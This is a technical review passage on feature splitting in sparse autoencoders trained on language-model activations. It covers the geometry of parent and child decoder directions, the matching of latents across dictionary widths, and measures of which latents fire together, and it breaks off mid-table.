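# Geometry and co-occurrence of split feature families in sparse autoencoders

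## Sparse autoencoders and what a split family is

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can name, called features. One feature might respond to Arabic script, another to DNA sequences. Researchers choose the number of features in advance. When they train a second autoencoder with more features, several narrower features often replace a broad one from the first, each covering part of its subject. The broad feature and the narrower ones make up a split family.

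### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it represents each token as an activation vector, a list of d numbers that later layers take as input. Interpreting this vector one number (one neuron) at a time works badly. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the d-dimensional space and letting the directions overlap a little. On this view, the overlap does limited harm because only a few concepts are present on any one token.

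If that is right, an activation vector x should be close to a short sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, each fᵢ is a number for how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant offset. There are usually more directions than dimensions (n is larger than d), but on a given token nearly all the fᵢ are zero. A sparse autoencoder learns the directions, along with a quick rule for computing the strengths. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it has two steps:

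encoder: f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

decoder: x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of Wₑ is the encoder direction of one unit. The encoder takes the dot product of that row and the centred activation vector, then adds a bias. The unit fires if the result is above zero. The matching column of W_d is the unit's decoder direction, dᵢ in the sum above, and the unit adds fᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction x̂.

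Many papers call these units "features". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer "latents" in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, because researchers are still trying to establish whether a unit matches anything the model represents. This distinction matters for split families, so "latent" here always means a unit of the autoencoder and "concept" means something the language model represents. The autoencoder's width, n, is its number of latents.

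### How training enforces sparsity

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss small, on average over a very large number of activation vectors (8 billion of them in the 2023 study):

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared error rewards an accurate reconstruction, while the L1 penalty increases in proportion to the total activation, with a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. Without some such penalty, the decomposition would mean little. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a dense set of coordinates can often be rotated into another that reconstructs just as well, so no single coordinate need have a stable meaning. The decoder directions have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ.

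Researchers usually want few latents to fire, whatever their strength. The average number active per token is called L0. The count on a given token changes in whole-number jumps, which makes it awkward for gradient-based training. The L1 penalty is a smoother substitute, but it also lowers the strengths the autoencoder assigns to latents. Suppose a single latent fires, its direction is exactly right, and its true strength is a. If the autoencoder assigns it strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2 (provided a is large enough). Every such strength is therefore too low by λ/2.

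In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty. Their TopK encoder computes a score for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is k. The loss is the squared error alone. The group, at OpenAI, used this method to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Other designs have since become common. BatchTopK fixes the average count over a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. All these designs keep the two sets of directions and limit or penalize firing, which puts pressure on every latent in the autoencoder.

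### Decoder directions and cosine similarity

Researchers usually interpret a latent geometrically by its decoder direction, because this is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. They can therefore add it to the activations to strengthen the supposed concept, or subtract it to weaken the concept. In the one-layer model of their 2023 study, Bricken and colleagues could multiply a decoder direction by the model's output weights to estimate which next tokens it made more likely. For their Arabic latent, these were mostly pieces of Arabic characters.

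The encoder direction, by contrast, is used to pick out the right tokens while ignoring similar ones, and the best direction for that may not be the direction of the concept. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the study, made this argument in a comment published with it.

To compare two directions u and v, researchers use cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

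cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In Nanda's replication, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the two directions typically differ substantially.

In a space of many dimensions, a cosine of 0.5 is far larger than chance would produce. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors lies along axis one, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d. For d = 2,048, that is about 0.02. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which uses the same baseline to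 compare documents, puts more than 99.7% of random pairs within three times the typical size. At d = 2,048, a cosine of 0.1 between two directions chosen in advance is therefore hard to attribute to chance.

The nearest of 16,384 random directions to a given vector will have a cosine of about 0.09 with it at that dimension, so a "best match" needs a higher threshold than a single pair does. The calculation also assumes that vectors are spread evenly in all directions, which real activations are not. The cosine between unrelated latents of the same autoencoder is a fairer baseline, where a study provides it.

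A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the directions are right. Shi and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders of matching width explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any decoder direction. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Zhao calls decoder columns "candidate feature directions", which seems suitably cautious.

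### One latent becomes three

The standard example of splitting comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained autoencoders of increasing width on the same one-layer model. One subject they followed was base64, which encodes arbitrary data in 64 printable characters and appears in web pages and e-mail attachments as long strings of apparent gibberish.

At width 512 there was one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. At width 4,096 there were three, which together seemed to cover the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters in base64 strings and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They then found that it responded to base64 strings that encode ASCII text (plain English characters and punctuation). At width 16,384 there were many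 more base64 latents. This replacement of one broad latent by several narrower ones as width grows is called feature splitting.

The model may have all these finer concepts, which the narrow autoencoder blurred together. Bricken and colleagues conjectured something similar, that there is an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small autoencoder returns a coarse summary of each cluster. The digit latent gives this some support, because it differs from the letter latent in its effect on predictions as well as in when it fires. It promotes digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does. The model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit is almost never followed by another, and the model appears to have learned this.

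A wider autoencoder can also split latents when there is no finer structure to find. Shi and colleagues report a test on artificial data made of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, for which the right number of latents was two. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty weights. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by filling the space with directions, but we would learn nothing from it. Each split therefore needs separate evidence that it reflects structure in the model.

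Splitting persists in transcoders, newer and close relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that the number of live latents in transcoders grew almost in proportion to dictionary size between about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. A further check indicated that the growth came from splitting rather than new concepts. The paper's own method, which decomposes the model's weights instead of its activations, had 6,500 to 7,000 live components regardless of how many were available.

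### Two senses of "parent"

In the base64 family, the parent and the children belong to different autoencoders. The parent is the latent at width 512, and no single latent at width 4,096 does its old job. This is a cross-width parent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats latents as sets and writes the relation as

θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ θ₂ ∪ … ∪ θᵣ, with θⱼ ∩ θₗ ≈ ∅ for j ≠ l

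In words, the parent fires on roughly all the tokens that any of its children fire on, and the children (siblings of one another) hardly overlap. The lack of overlap seems doubtful as a general rule, because in the base64 example, strings that encode ASCII text are themselves made of letters and digits. We have to measure whether the three latents ever fire on the same token.

Other studies look for the parent inside the same autoencoder as the children. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call one concept the parent of another if it is present whenever the other is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "the word *short*". They found a latent for each of these concepts in an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The "starts with S" latent, the in-dictionary parent, did not fire on the token "short", although it would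 be expected to fire wherever the "short" latent does. This is called absorption. The child's decoder direction already contains the parent's, so the parent latent does not need to fire as well.

The two kinds of parent behave differently because of how the autoencoders are trained. A cross-width parent and its children are never used in the same reconstruction, so they can fire on the same token without either autoencoder being penalized for the overlap. An in-dictionary parent shares a sparsity budget with its children, and every extra latent that fires uses up some of it.

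A family can lack a parent latent in the dictionary. In a single autoencoder of about 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues also found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". A classifier that used both latents predicted "starts with L" much better than one restricted to a single latent. The two latents are siblings, and the dictionary does not seem to contain a broader "starts with L" latent as their parent.

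### Using one latent as a detector

Bricken and colleagues listed monitoring among the uses of a good decomposition, which would mean finding the latent for a worrying behaviour and watching whether it fires. Splitting makes this risky because that latent may miss some cases. Their main Arabic latent, at width 4,096, missed several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic latent fired on those instances. The "starts with S" latent scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. Someone who glanced at its strongest examples would have had no reason to suspect that it misses "short". Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples have so far done better. In a 2025 comparison on 500 concepts that Shi and colleagues review, five supervised methods beat autoencoder latents at detection.

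How bad the problem is and what can be done about it depend on where a split family's decoder directions lie and which of its latents fire together. If the children's directions are close to their parent's and to each other's, a person who has found one member can find the rest by searching for directions with high cosine similarity to it, and an edit along one child's direction will also push along the parent's. If siblings don't fire together, each child detects only part of the concept, and a detector for the whole concept has to combine the family.

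A latent's direction is not enough to infer when it fires, or the reverse. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test in which some latents matched a known direction well but never fired when that direction was present. This also complicates any comparison with the theory that language models represent hierarchies of concepts by orthogonal directions, because that theory concerns the geometry of concepts and does not directly predict when an autoencoder's latents fire.

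## How child decoder directions lie around the parent

A child latent's decoder direction usually points partly along its parent's, but the angle between them varies widely. Some children lie within 45 degrees of the parent. Others lie about 70 degrees away, which is still far closer than two random directions would typically be in a space of thousands of dimensions.

### Maps and neighbourhoods

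The earliest evidence came from a 2023 plot by Bricken and colleagues. They pooled the decoder directions of their three dictionaries (512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents) and drew them on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that arranges points so that nearest neighbours in the original space stay together. The base64 latents formed one cluster and the Arabic latents another, and there were many other tight clusters for specific contexts. The researchers concluded that similar latents have small angles between their directions.

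The map supports part of that. Latents that people had grouped by subject also turned out to be neighbours in the 512-dimensional space, which wasn't guaranteed. But the map doesn't show how large the angles are. UMAP rescales distances around each point according to local density, so siblings with a cosine of 0.4 can form as tight a cluster as siblings with a cosine of 0.9. The map also has only two dimensions. At most three points on a plane can be equally far from one another, so the map must distort a parent surrounded by four evenly spaced children.

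In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. They then picked a latent and used cosine similarity to find the decoder directions closest to its own. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest autoencoder split into two latents at 4 million and eleven at 34 million, all close to the original.

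In the autoencoders with 4 million and 34 million latents, 35% and 65% of the latents never fired, compared with 2% at 1 million. The numbers of live latents are in the ratio 1 : 2.7 : 11, so the San Francisco family grew about as fast as the number of live latents. This is only one family, so the match may be a coincidence. Wider autoencoders also contain latents that have no parent. For example, the same neighbourhood contained a group of earthquake latents at 4 million and 34 million, but none of the nearest latents at 1 million seemed related to them.

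The boundary of such a family is hard to define. The latents closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge were for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Cosine similarity fell gradually as the concepts became less related, so anyone listing a parent's children has to choose a cut-off.

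### Children on a cone

A simple model helps in reading these cosines. Suppose the parent p and all its children have length 1, and every child makes the same angle t with the parent. Then child i is

cᵢ = cos(t) p + sin(t) uᵢ

where uᵢ is a unit vector at right angles to p. The term cos(t) p is what the child shares with the parent, and sin(t) uᵢ is its child-specific part. The children lie on a cone with the parent as its axis. When we take the dot product of two siblings, the cross terms vanish because p·uᵢ = 0, which leaves

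cᵢ·cⱼ = cos²(t) + sin²(t) (uᵢ·uⱼ)

If four children each have a cosine of 0.8 with their parent (an angle of 37 degrees) and their child-specific parts are orthogonal to one another, every pair of siblings has a cosine of 0.8² = 0.64.

The child-specific parts could also point as far apart as possible, forming a regular simplex. With four children, they would point from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. The n unit vectors of a regular simplex add up to zero, and every pair has the same dot product, r. The squared length of their sum is n + n(n − 1)r, and setting this to zero gives r = −1/(n − 1). For four children, r is −1/3, so the sibling cosine is 0.64 − 0.36/3 = 0.52.

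| Parent–child cosine | Angle to parent | Sibling cosine, orthogonal parts | Sibling cosine, simplex of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 0.70 | 46° | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 0.35 | 70° | 0.12 | −0.17 |

In the simplex case the mean of the children points exactly along the parent:

(c₁ + … + cₙ)/n = cos(t) p + sin(t) (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n = cos(t) p

because the uᵢ cancel. With orthogonal parts they don't cancel, and the mean of four children at cosine 0.8 lies about 21 degrees from the parent. Adding more children shrinks that gap.

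The squared length of a sum can't be negative, so the average of uᵢ·uⱼ can't fall below −1/(n − 1). Four children at cosine 0.8 to their parent must therefore have an average sibling cosine of at least 0.52, and eleven must have at least 0.60. If the children in a family all lie close to their parent, their similarity to one another follows from that and isn't a separate finding.

A little evidence suggests that real parents sit near the middle of their children. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a blog post about autoencoders trained on the small language model GPT-2, Bussmann and Leask mention a weekday latent at width 768 that splits into separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on at width 49,152. In a comment on the post, they said that the weekday latent seemed close to the mean of the day latents. A simplex would produce this, but so would other arrangements, such as seven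 child-specific parts evenly spaced around a circle, which also sum to zero. At a parent–child cosine of 0.8, adjacent days on the circle would have a cosine of 0.86 and the most distant ones 0.32. The average would be 0.58, exactly as for a simplex of seven, so the average sibling cosine doesn't determine the shape of a family.

### Measured cosines and their baselines

The 1/√d baseline assumes that directions are spread evenly. Real dictionaries are more crowded along some axes than others, so a stricter baseline draws random directions with the same covariance as the real ones. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes, the typical cosine between two such directions is about

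√(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

which goes back to 1/√d when all the variances are equal.

We can estimate the size of this effect from *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025), which trained TopK autoencoders of 16,384 to 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. It found that the variances of the decoder directions fell off with rank roughly as a power law, with exponents between 0.54 and 0.72. If that law held across all 2,304 dimensions of the model's activations, the typical cosine would be between 0.03 and 0.06, compared with 0.02 for evenly spread directions. The best match among 16,384 unrelated directions could then reach about 0.2, so a cosine of 0.1 between neighbours is much less significant than it would be if directions were evenly spread.

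Nobody seems to have published a full distribution of parent–child or sibling cosines against a baseline of this kind. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) comes closest, with a distribution of nearest-neighbour cosines. They were looking for nearly parallel latents, which they would expect if an autoencoder used many latents to tile a continuous variable. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, the nearest-neighbour cosines were well above the random level, but few were extremely high. They examined the cosines above 0.97 in one autoencoder and found that those neighbours were dead latents. A typical latent therefore has a neighbour at a moderate angle, but these figures don't show whether that neighbour is a parent, a sibling or something else.

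The most detailed figures for a single family come from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained TopK autoencoders, with widths from 512 to 131,072, on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. One family in the autoencoders for Google's gemini-embedding-2 detects the prefix "a" and two-letter prefixes such as "ab" and "ap". Peng and colleagues took the latents at width 131,072 as stand-ins for the model's real concepts and wrote the directions of narrower autoencoders as mixtures of them. At width 2,048, three of the children were

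"ab" latent ≈ 0.85 ab + 0.36 a

"ap" latent ≈ 0.84 ap + 0.34 a

"as" latent ≈ 0.79 as + 0.36 a

where the terms on the right are the directions at width 131,072, and the mixtures leave out concepts outside the family.

These are cone equations with measured coefficients. The stand-ins are nearly orthogonal, so each child has a cosine of about 0.35 with the "a" direction, an angle of 70 degrees. The shared part alone gives two siblings a cosine of about 0.36 × 0.34 = 0.12. Peng and colleagues measured sibling cosines directly at width 32,768 and found a median of 0.144 over 231 pairs of a-prefix latents. If the child-specific parts are orthogonal, that corresponds to a parent–child cosine of √0.144 = 0.38. The two estimates come from different widths, so their agreement is only rough support for the model. Uniformly random directions in this 3,072-dimensional space would have a typical cosine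 of 0.018.

At width 131,072 the median fell to 0.008, no higher than chance. Peng and colleagues see this as evidence that siblings share a direction only while the dictionary is too small or allows too few active latents. If they are right, the San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet would also have less similar directions in a better-trained autoencoder.

However, the autoencoders differed in both width and L0, the number of latents used per text. The one at width 32,768 used 64 latents per text and the one at 131,072 used 128. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the average absolute cosine between decoder directions was lowest at the correct L0 and rose when L0 was too high or too low. The drop from 0.144 to 0.008 therefore can't be attributed to width alone. It does show that the angle between siblings depends partly on the autoencoder's training, so a cosine from one dictionary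 is weak evidence about how the language model itself arranges its concepts.

### Stitching autoencoders of different widths

Researchers also use cosine similarity to decide which latents in a wider autoencoder refine a latent from a narrower one and which are new. To test such decisions, Bussmann and Leask found the highest cosine similarity between each latent in a GPT-2 autoencoder of width 1,536 and any latent in an autoencoder of width 768. They then added the wider autoencoder's latents one at a time to the narrower autoencoder and measured the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if the added latent carries new information and rise if it repeats existing information, because the combined autoencoder then adds the same thing twice.

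The "make sure" latent, which fires on that phrase, is an example of a new latent. Its closest counterpart at width 768 has a cosine of only 0.35 with it and responds to words like "suggest" and "note". On inputs where the "make sure" latent fired, the narrower autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the wider autoencoder's was 0.29 higher. By contrast, a latent for the word "with" had a cosine of 0.99 with its counterpart.

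They put the dividing line at 0.7, about where most latents went from reducing the error to increasing it, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

| Highest cosine with the narrower autoencoder | Latents | Reduced the error when added | Increased the error when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 879 | 281 | 598 |

A low cosine was therefore a good sign of new information, since 96% of the novel latents helped. Adding all 657 of them reduced the error by almost 10%. A high cosine was a much less reliable sign of redundancy, since about a third of the latents above the threshold still helped. Many of those may be children whose child-specific part helped even though the part they share with the parent was already present.

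Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, turned this into a procedure for moving from one autoencoder to a wider one. They linked every pair of latents across the two widths whose cosine was above the threshold and treated each connected group as a family. They first added the novel latents, then replaced each family's latents from the narrower autoencoder with those from the wider one. They went from width 768 to 12,288 in four doublings, and both adding and swapping improved reconstruction on average. Swaps also almost always reduced the number of active latents, as we would expect if the children represent the parent's information more sparsely.

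In a control comparison between GPT-2 autoencoders of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart above 0.7, so about 6% would look "novel" without any change in width. When the width increases from 768 to 1,536, 43% look novel, and retraining noise can explain only a small part of that.

The threshold differs between models. For two Gemma Scope autoencoders, of widths 16,384 and 32,768, the threshold separating helpful from redundant latents was about 0.4. A study that applied 0.7 to Gemma 2 would have labelled many refinements as new. Anyone using the method on another model would have to repeat the error test to find the right threshold.

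The choice also matters for latents with more than one parent. Leask and colleagues found some, and give the example of a "blue square" latent that combines "blue" and "square". An equal mixture of two orthogonal parents has a cosine of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with each, just above the GPT-2 threshold. An equal mixture of three such parents has a cosine of 0.58 with each and would count as novel although it contains nothing new. This can't have happened often between widths 768 and 1,536, because redundant mixtures should increase the error and only 29 of the 657 novel latents increased it. It could be a bigger problem at larger widths, where there are more old directions to combine.

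Peng and colleagues measured how many latents from a narrower dictionary survive as the dictionary grows. They called a latent persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, at every larger width. At width 4,096, 73% of latents were persistent for gemini-embedding-2 and 69% for llama-embed-nemotron-8b. When they matched latents by the correlation between their activations instead, 60% and 66% were persistent. Most directions thus seem to survive several doublings of the dictionary's width, which would be surprising if splitting replaced every broad latent. But the "a" family shows that a direction can survive even when its latent no longer serves its original function.

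### Neighbours within one dictionary

Cross-width comparisons reveal little about where parents and children lie when they share a dictionary. Peter and Søgaard studied this in TopK autoencoders and in Matryoshka autoencoders, which have to reconstruct the activations from each of several nested parts of the dictionary, here the first 16,384 latents, the first 32,768 and all 65,536. For each latent, they found the five latents with the closest directions and plotted the average index of those five.

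The TopK plot showed a fairly uniform diagonal, meaning that latents tended to have neighbours with similar numbers. The Matryoshka plot had steps, with breaks at the boundaries between the parts. Peter and Søgaard interpret the steps as evidence that latents in each part form clusters with little similarity to latents in other parts. If broad latents are in the first part and narrow ones in the last, children in a Matryoshka dictionary would lie further from their parents than children do in the 2023 and 2024 maps.

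The plot is weak evidence for that, because averaging five positions can obscure the parent's position. Suppose a latent in the last part has its parent at position 5,000 and four siblings around position 55,000. The average is 45,000, still well inside the last part, even if the parent is the closest of the five. The plot also doesn't show how large the cosines are. The TopK diagonal is puzzling too. Peter and Søgaard attribute it to random initialization, but the numbering of an ordinary autoencoder is arbitrary, and random starting directions with adjacent numbers are no more alike than any others. A diagonal could also appear if the calculation counted each latent among its own five neighbours.

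In another experiment, they ranked the latents of wide TopK autoencoders by mean squared activation and kept only the top 16,384. An autoencoder cut down from 65,536 latents did better than one trained at 16,384 from the start, but worse than one cut down from 32,768. They think splitting probably explains why starting from 65,536 was worse. When a broad latent has split into several children, keeping only the strongest child loses the cases its siblings covered, even though their directions may be similar.

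### Where cosine matching fails

At width 512, the a-prefix family had a single broad latent, which Peng and colleagues write as 0.91 a plus small amounts of the two-letter directions. Using their coefficients and treating the stand-ins as orthogonal, we get cosines between this latent and its children at width 2,048 of about 0.40 for "ab", 0.33 for "ap" and 0.41 for "as". All three are far below 0.7, so a matcher with that threshold would call the children new latents and miss the split.

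Another latent at width 2,048, written as 0.92 a + 0.10 ah, has a cosine of about 0.84 with the old parent, so the matcher would count the parent as preserved. But the old latent fired on 96% of the "ab" examples and 99% of the "as" examples, while this one fires on 24% and 39%. Although the two directions are similar, a detector built on the new latent would miss most of the "ab" and "as" examples that the old one caught.

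One-to-one matching also handles families poorly. If a parent has four children, only one can be matched to it, and the other three must pair with other latents or go unmatched. A pairing can also seem reliable when the two directions are only loosely similar. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that matching by encoder directions and by decoder directions can choose the same partner for a latent even when both cosines are moderate.

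Latents that point in similar directions do not necessarily fire on the same tokens. In the GPT-2 autoencoders, Leask and colleagues found that decoder similarity closely tracked activation similarity for pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, with a coefficient of determination of 0.87. But *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that neither similarity constrains the other in general, even when reconstruction is perfect. Two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, for instance if each handles half of the relevant tokens. Two latents with orthogonal directions can also fire in exact proportion on every token.

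They also analyse an idealized split (t = 0 in the cone model) in which the children have exactly the parent's direction and divide its tokens among themselves. Each child's decoder cosine with the parent is then 1, however many children there are. The cosine between the parent's activations and a child's is the square root of that child's share of the parent's total squared activation, so it is 0.5 for each of four children with equal shares and 0.3 for each of eleven. Matching by activations therefore becomes harder as a family grows, even when matching by direction is easiest.

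Suvorikova and colleagues suggest matching latents by optimal transport, which doesn't require choosing a single partner for each one. Optimal transport finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Each latent's amount is its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, and the penalty is larger for moves between less similar latents. A parent's amount can go to several children, and in the idealized split each child receives exactly its share. In a full dictionary, the amounts are divided among all the latents, so the fraction that goes from a parent to each child is harder to interpret.

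*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that a latent in a TopK autoencoder can have a well-placed decoder direction and still hardly ever fire, because other latents almost always have higher scores and take the k available slots. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that cosine comparisons can also miss connections between layers of a language model, because two latents in an earlier layer can each have a low cosine with a later latent and still activate it together.

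Using encoder directions instead would not help find parents in the same dictionary. *Tree SAE* (2026) derives that, for a simplified training loss, a child's encoder direction is approximately its decoder direction minus k times the parent's decoder direction, where k is the overlap between the two decoder directions. In the cone model, k is cos(t), and the subtraction leaves sin(t) uᵢ, the child-specific part. This part is orthogonal to the parent's decoder direction, so a true child's encoder direction has near-zero cosine with it, as an unrelated latent's does.

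## Which latents in a family fire together

When a parent and its children are in the same dictionary, the parent usually fires along with each child, but the children seldom fire together. There are exceptions, since some parents do not fire where a child does, and some siblings regularly fire on the same token. Common measures of co-occurrence can also give different results for the same pair. One of them, activation coverage, can identify a latent as the parent of latents unrelated to it.

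### Ways of counting

In a sample of N tokens, let n(p) be the number on which latent p fires, n(c) the number on which latent c fires, and n(p, c) the number on which both fire. The raw co-occurrence count, n(p, c), tends to be higher for latents that fire often. Two independent latents fire together on about n(p)n(c)/N tokens, so if each fires on 10% of tokens, they share about 1% of the sample. A child that fires on one token in ten thousand can share at most 0.01% of the sample with any parent.

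Dividing by a firing frequency corrects for this, but it matters which frequency we choose. Activation coverage uses the child's:

coverage = n(p, c) / n(c)

Dividing the number of tokens on which parent and child both fire by n(c), the number on which the child fires, gives 1 if the parent fires wherever the child does. The parent's other tokens don't affect this score, so it favors parents that fire on many tokens. Dividing by n(p), the number on which the parent fires, instead gives the share of the parent's tokens on which the child also fires, which favors children that fire on many tokens.

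Jaccard similarity divides by the number of tokens on which at least one of the two fires:

J = n(p, c) / (n(p) + n(c) − n(p, c))

This is high only if the two latents fire on nearly the same tokens. A parent that fires on all of a child's tokens, and ten times as often overall, has a Jaccard similarity of just 0.1 with it. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

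φ = (N n(p, c) − n(p)n(c)) / √(n(p)(N − n(p)) n(c)(N − n(c)))

The phi coefficient is 0 for independent latents and negative for latents that fire together on fewer tokens than expected by chance. When both latents fire rarely, it is close to n(p, c)/√(n(p)n(c)), which falls between Jaccard similarity and coverage if the child fires less often than the parent.

All of these ignore how strongly a latent fires. Masked cosine similarity, which Bricken and colleagues used to link latents across dictionaries, takes this into account. For each pair, they computed the cosine between the two latents' activations on only the tokens where one of them fires, did the same for the other latent's tokens, and kept the larger value. They linked the pair if this value exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph small enough to read while still showing some of the splitting. The mask helps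 because a narrow child is inactive on most of its parent's tokens, and including those tokens would lower the cosine.

If every firing had the same strength, the masked cosine over the child's tokens would be

n(p, c) / √(n(p, c) n(c)) = √coverage

so a threshold of 0.4 would correspond to a coverage of only 0.16. Real activations vary, which makes the conversion approximate, but 0.4 is clearly a lenient threshold.

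Some invented numbers show how the measures behave. Suppose that in a million tokens an "animal" latent fires on 1,000, a "dog" latent on 300, a "cat" latent on 200 and a "horse" latent on 100. The animal latent fires on 294 of the dog latent's tokens, 190 of the cat latent's and 97 of the horse latent's. The dog and cat latents fire together twice, the dog and horse latents once, and the cat and horse latents never. For siblings, the coverage column gives the share of the rarer latent's firings on which the other latent also fires. The masked cosines are calculated assuming equal strengths.

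| Pair | Tokens shared | Coverage | Masked cosine | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal, dog | 294 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| animal, cat | 190 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| animal, horse | 97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| dog, cat | 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| dog, horse | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| cat, horse | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every measure separates the parent–child pairs from the sibling pairs. Coverage is almost the same for the three children, while Jaccard similarity and phi are lower for rarer children, even though the animal latent fires on nearly all the horse tokens.

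The siblings' overlap is tiny, but it can still be above chance. If the dog and cat latents fired independently, they would be expected to share 300 × 200 / 1,000,000 = 0.06 tokens, so two shared tokens is about 33 times the chance level. A study could therefore correctly conclude that siblings exclude each other if it compares them with their parent, or that they co-occur if it compares them with chance.

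### Families built from co-occurrence

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for families without using decoder directions. They trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings of scientific abstracts, about 272,000 from astronomy and 153,000 from machine learning. Each abstract has one embedding, so two latents "fire together" here if they fire on the same abstract. This condition is looser than firing on the same token, because an abstract can cover several topics.

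They first kept only the latents whose firing a language model could predict well from a short label. For each pair, they divided the co-occurrence count by the firing frequency of one of the two latents and discarded values below 0.1. From the remaining pairs, they built a maximum spanning tree, which links latents without forming loops and has the largest possible total weight. They pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one. They then ran a depth-first search along the links from each latent with no incoming link. All the latents reached in a search formed a family, with the starting latent as the parent. To find smaller families inside larger ones, they removed the parents and rebuilt the tree, for a total of three rounds. They dropped any family that largely duplicated another.

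The families typically had five to seven members. O'Neill and colleagues reordered the co-occurrence matrix to put each family's members side by side, so the families appeared as blocks along the diagonal. In each block, the parent's row and column were full because every child fired with the parent, but the rest was mostly empty because few children fired with each other.

They summarised this as the ratio of parent–child co-occurrence to sibling co-occurrence:

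| Latents available | Latents active per abstract | Ratio, astronomy | Ratio, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 16 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| 6,144 | 32 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| 9,216 | 64 | 6.9 | 1.2 |

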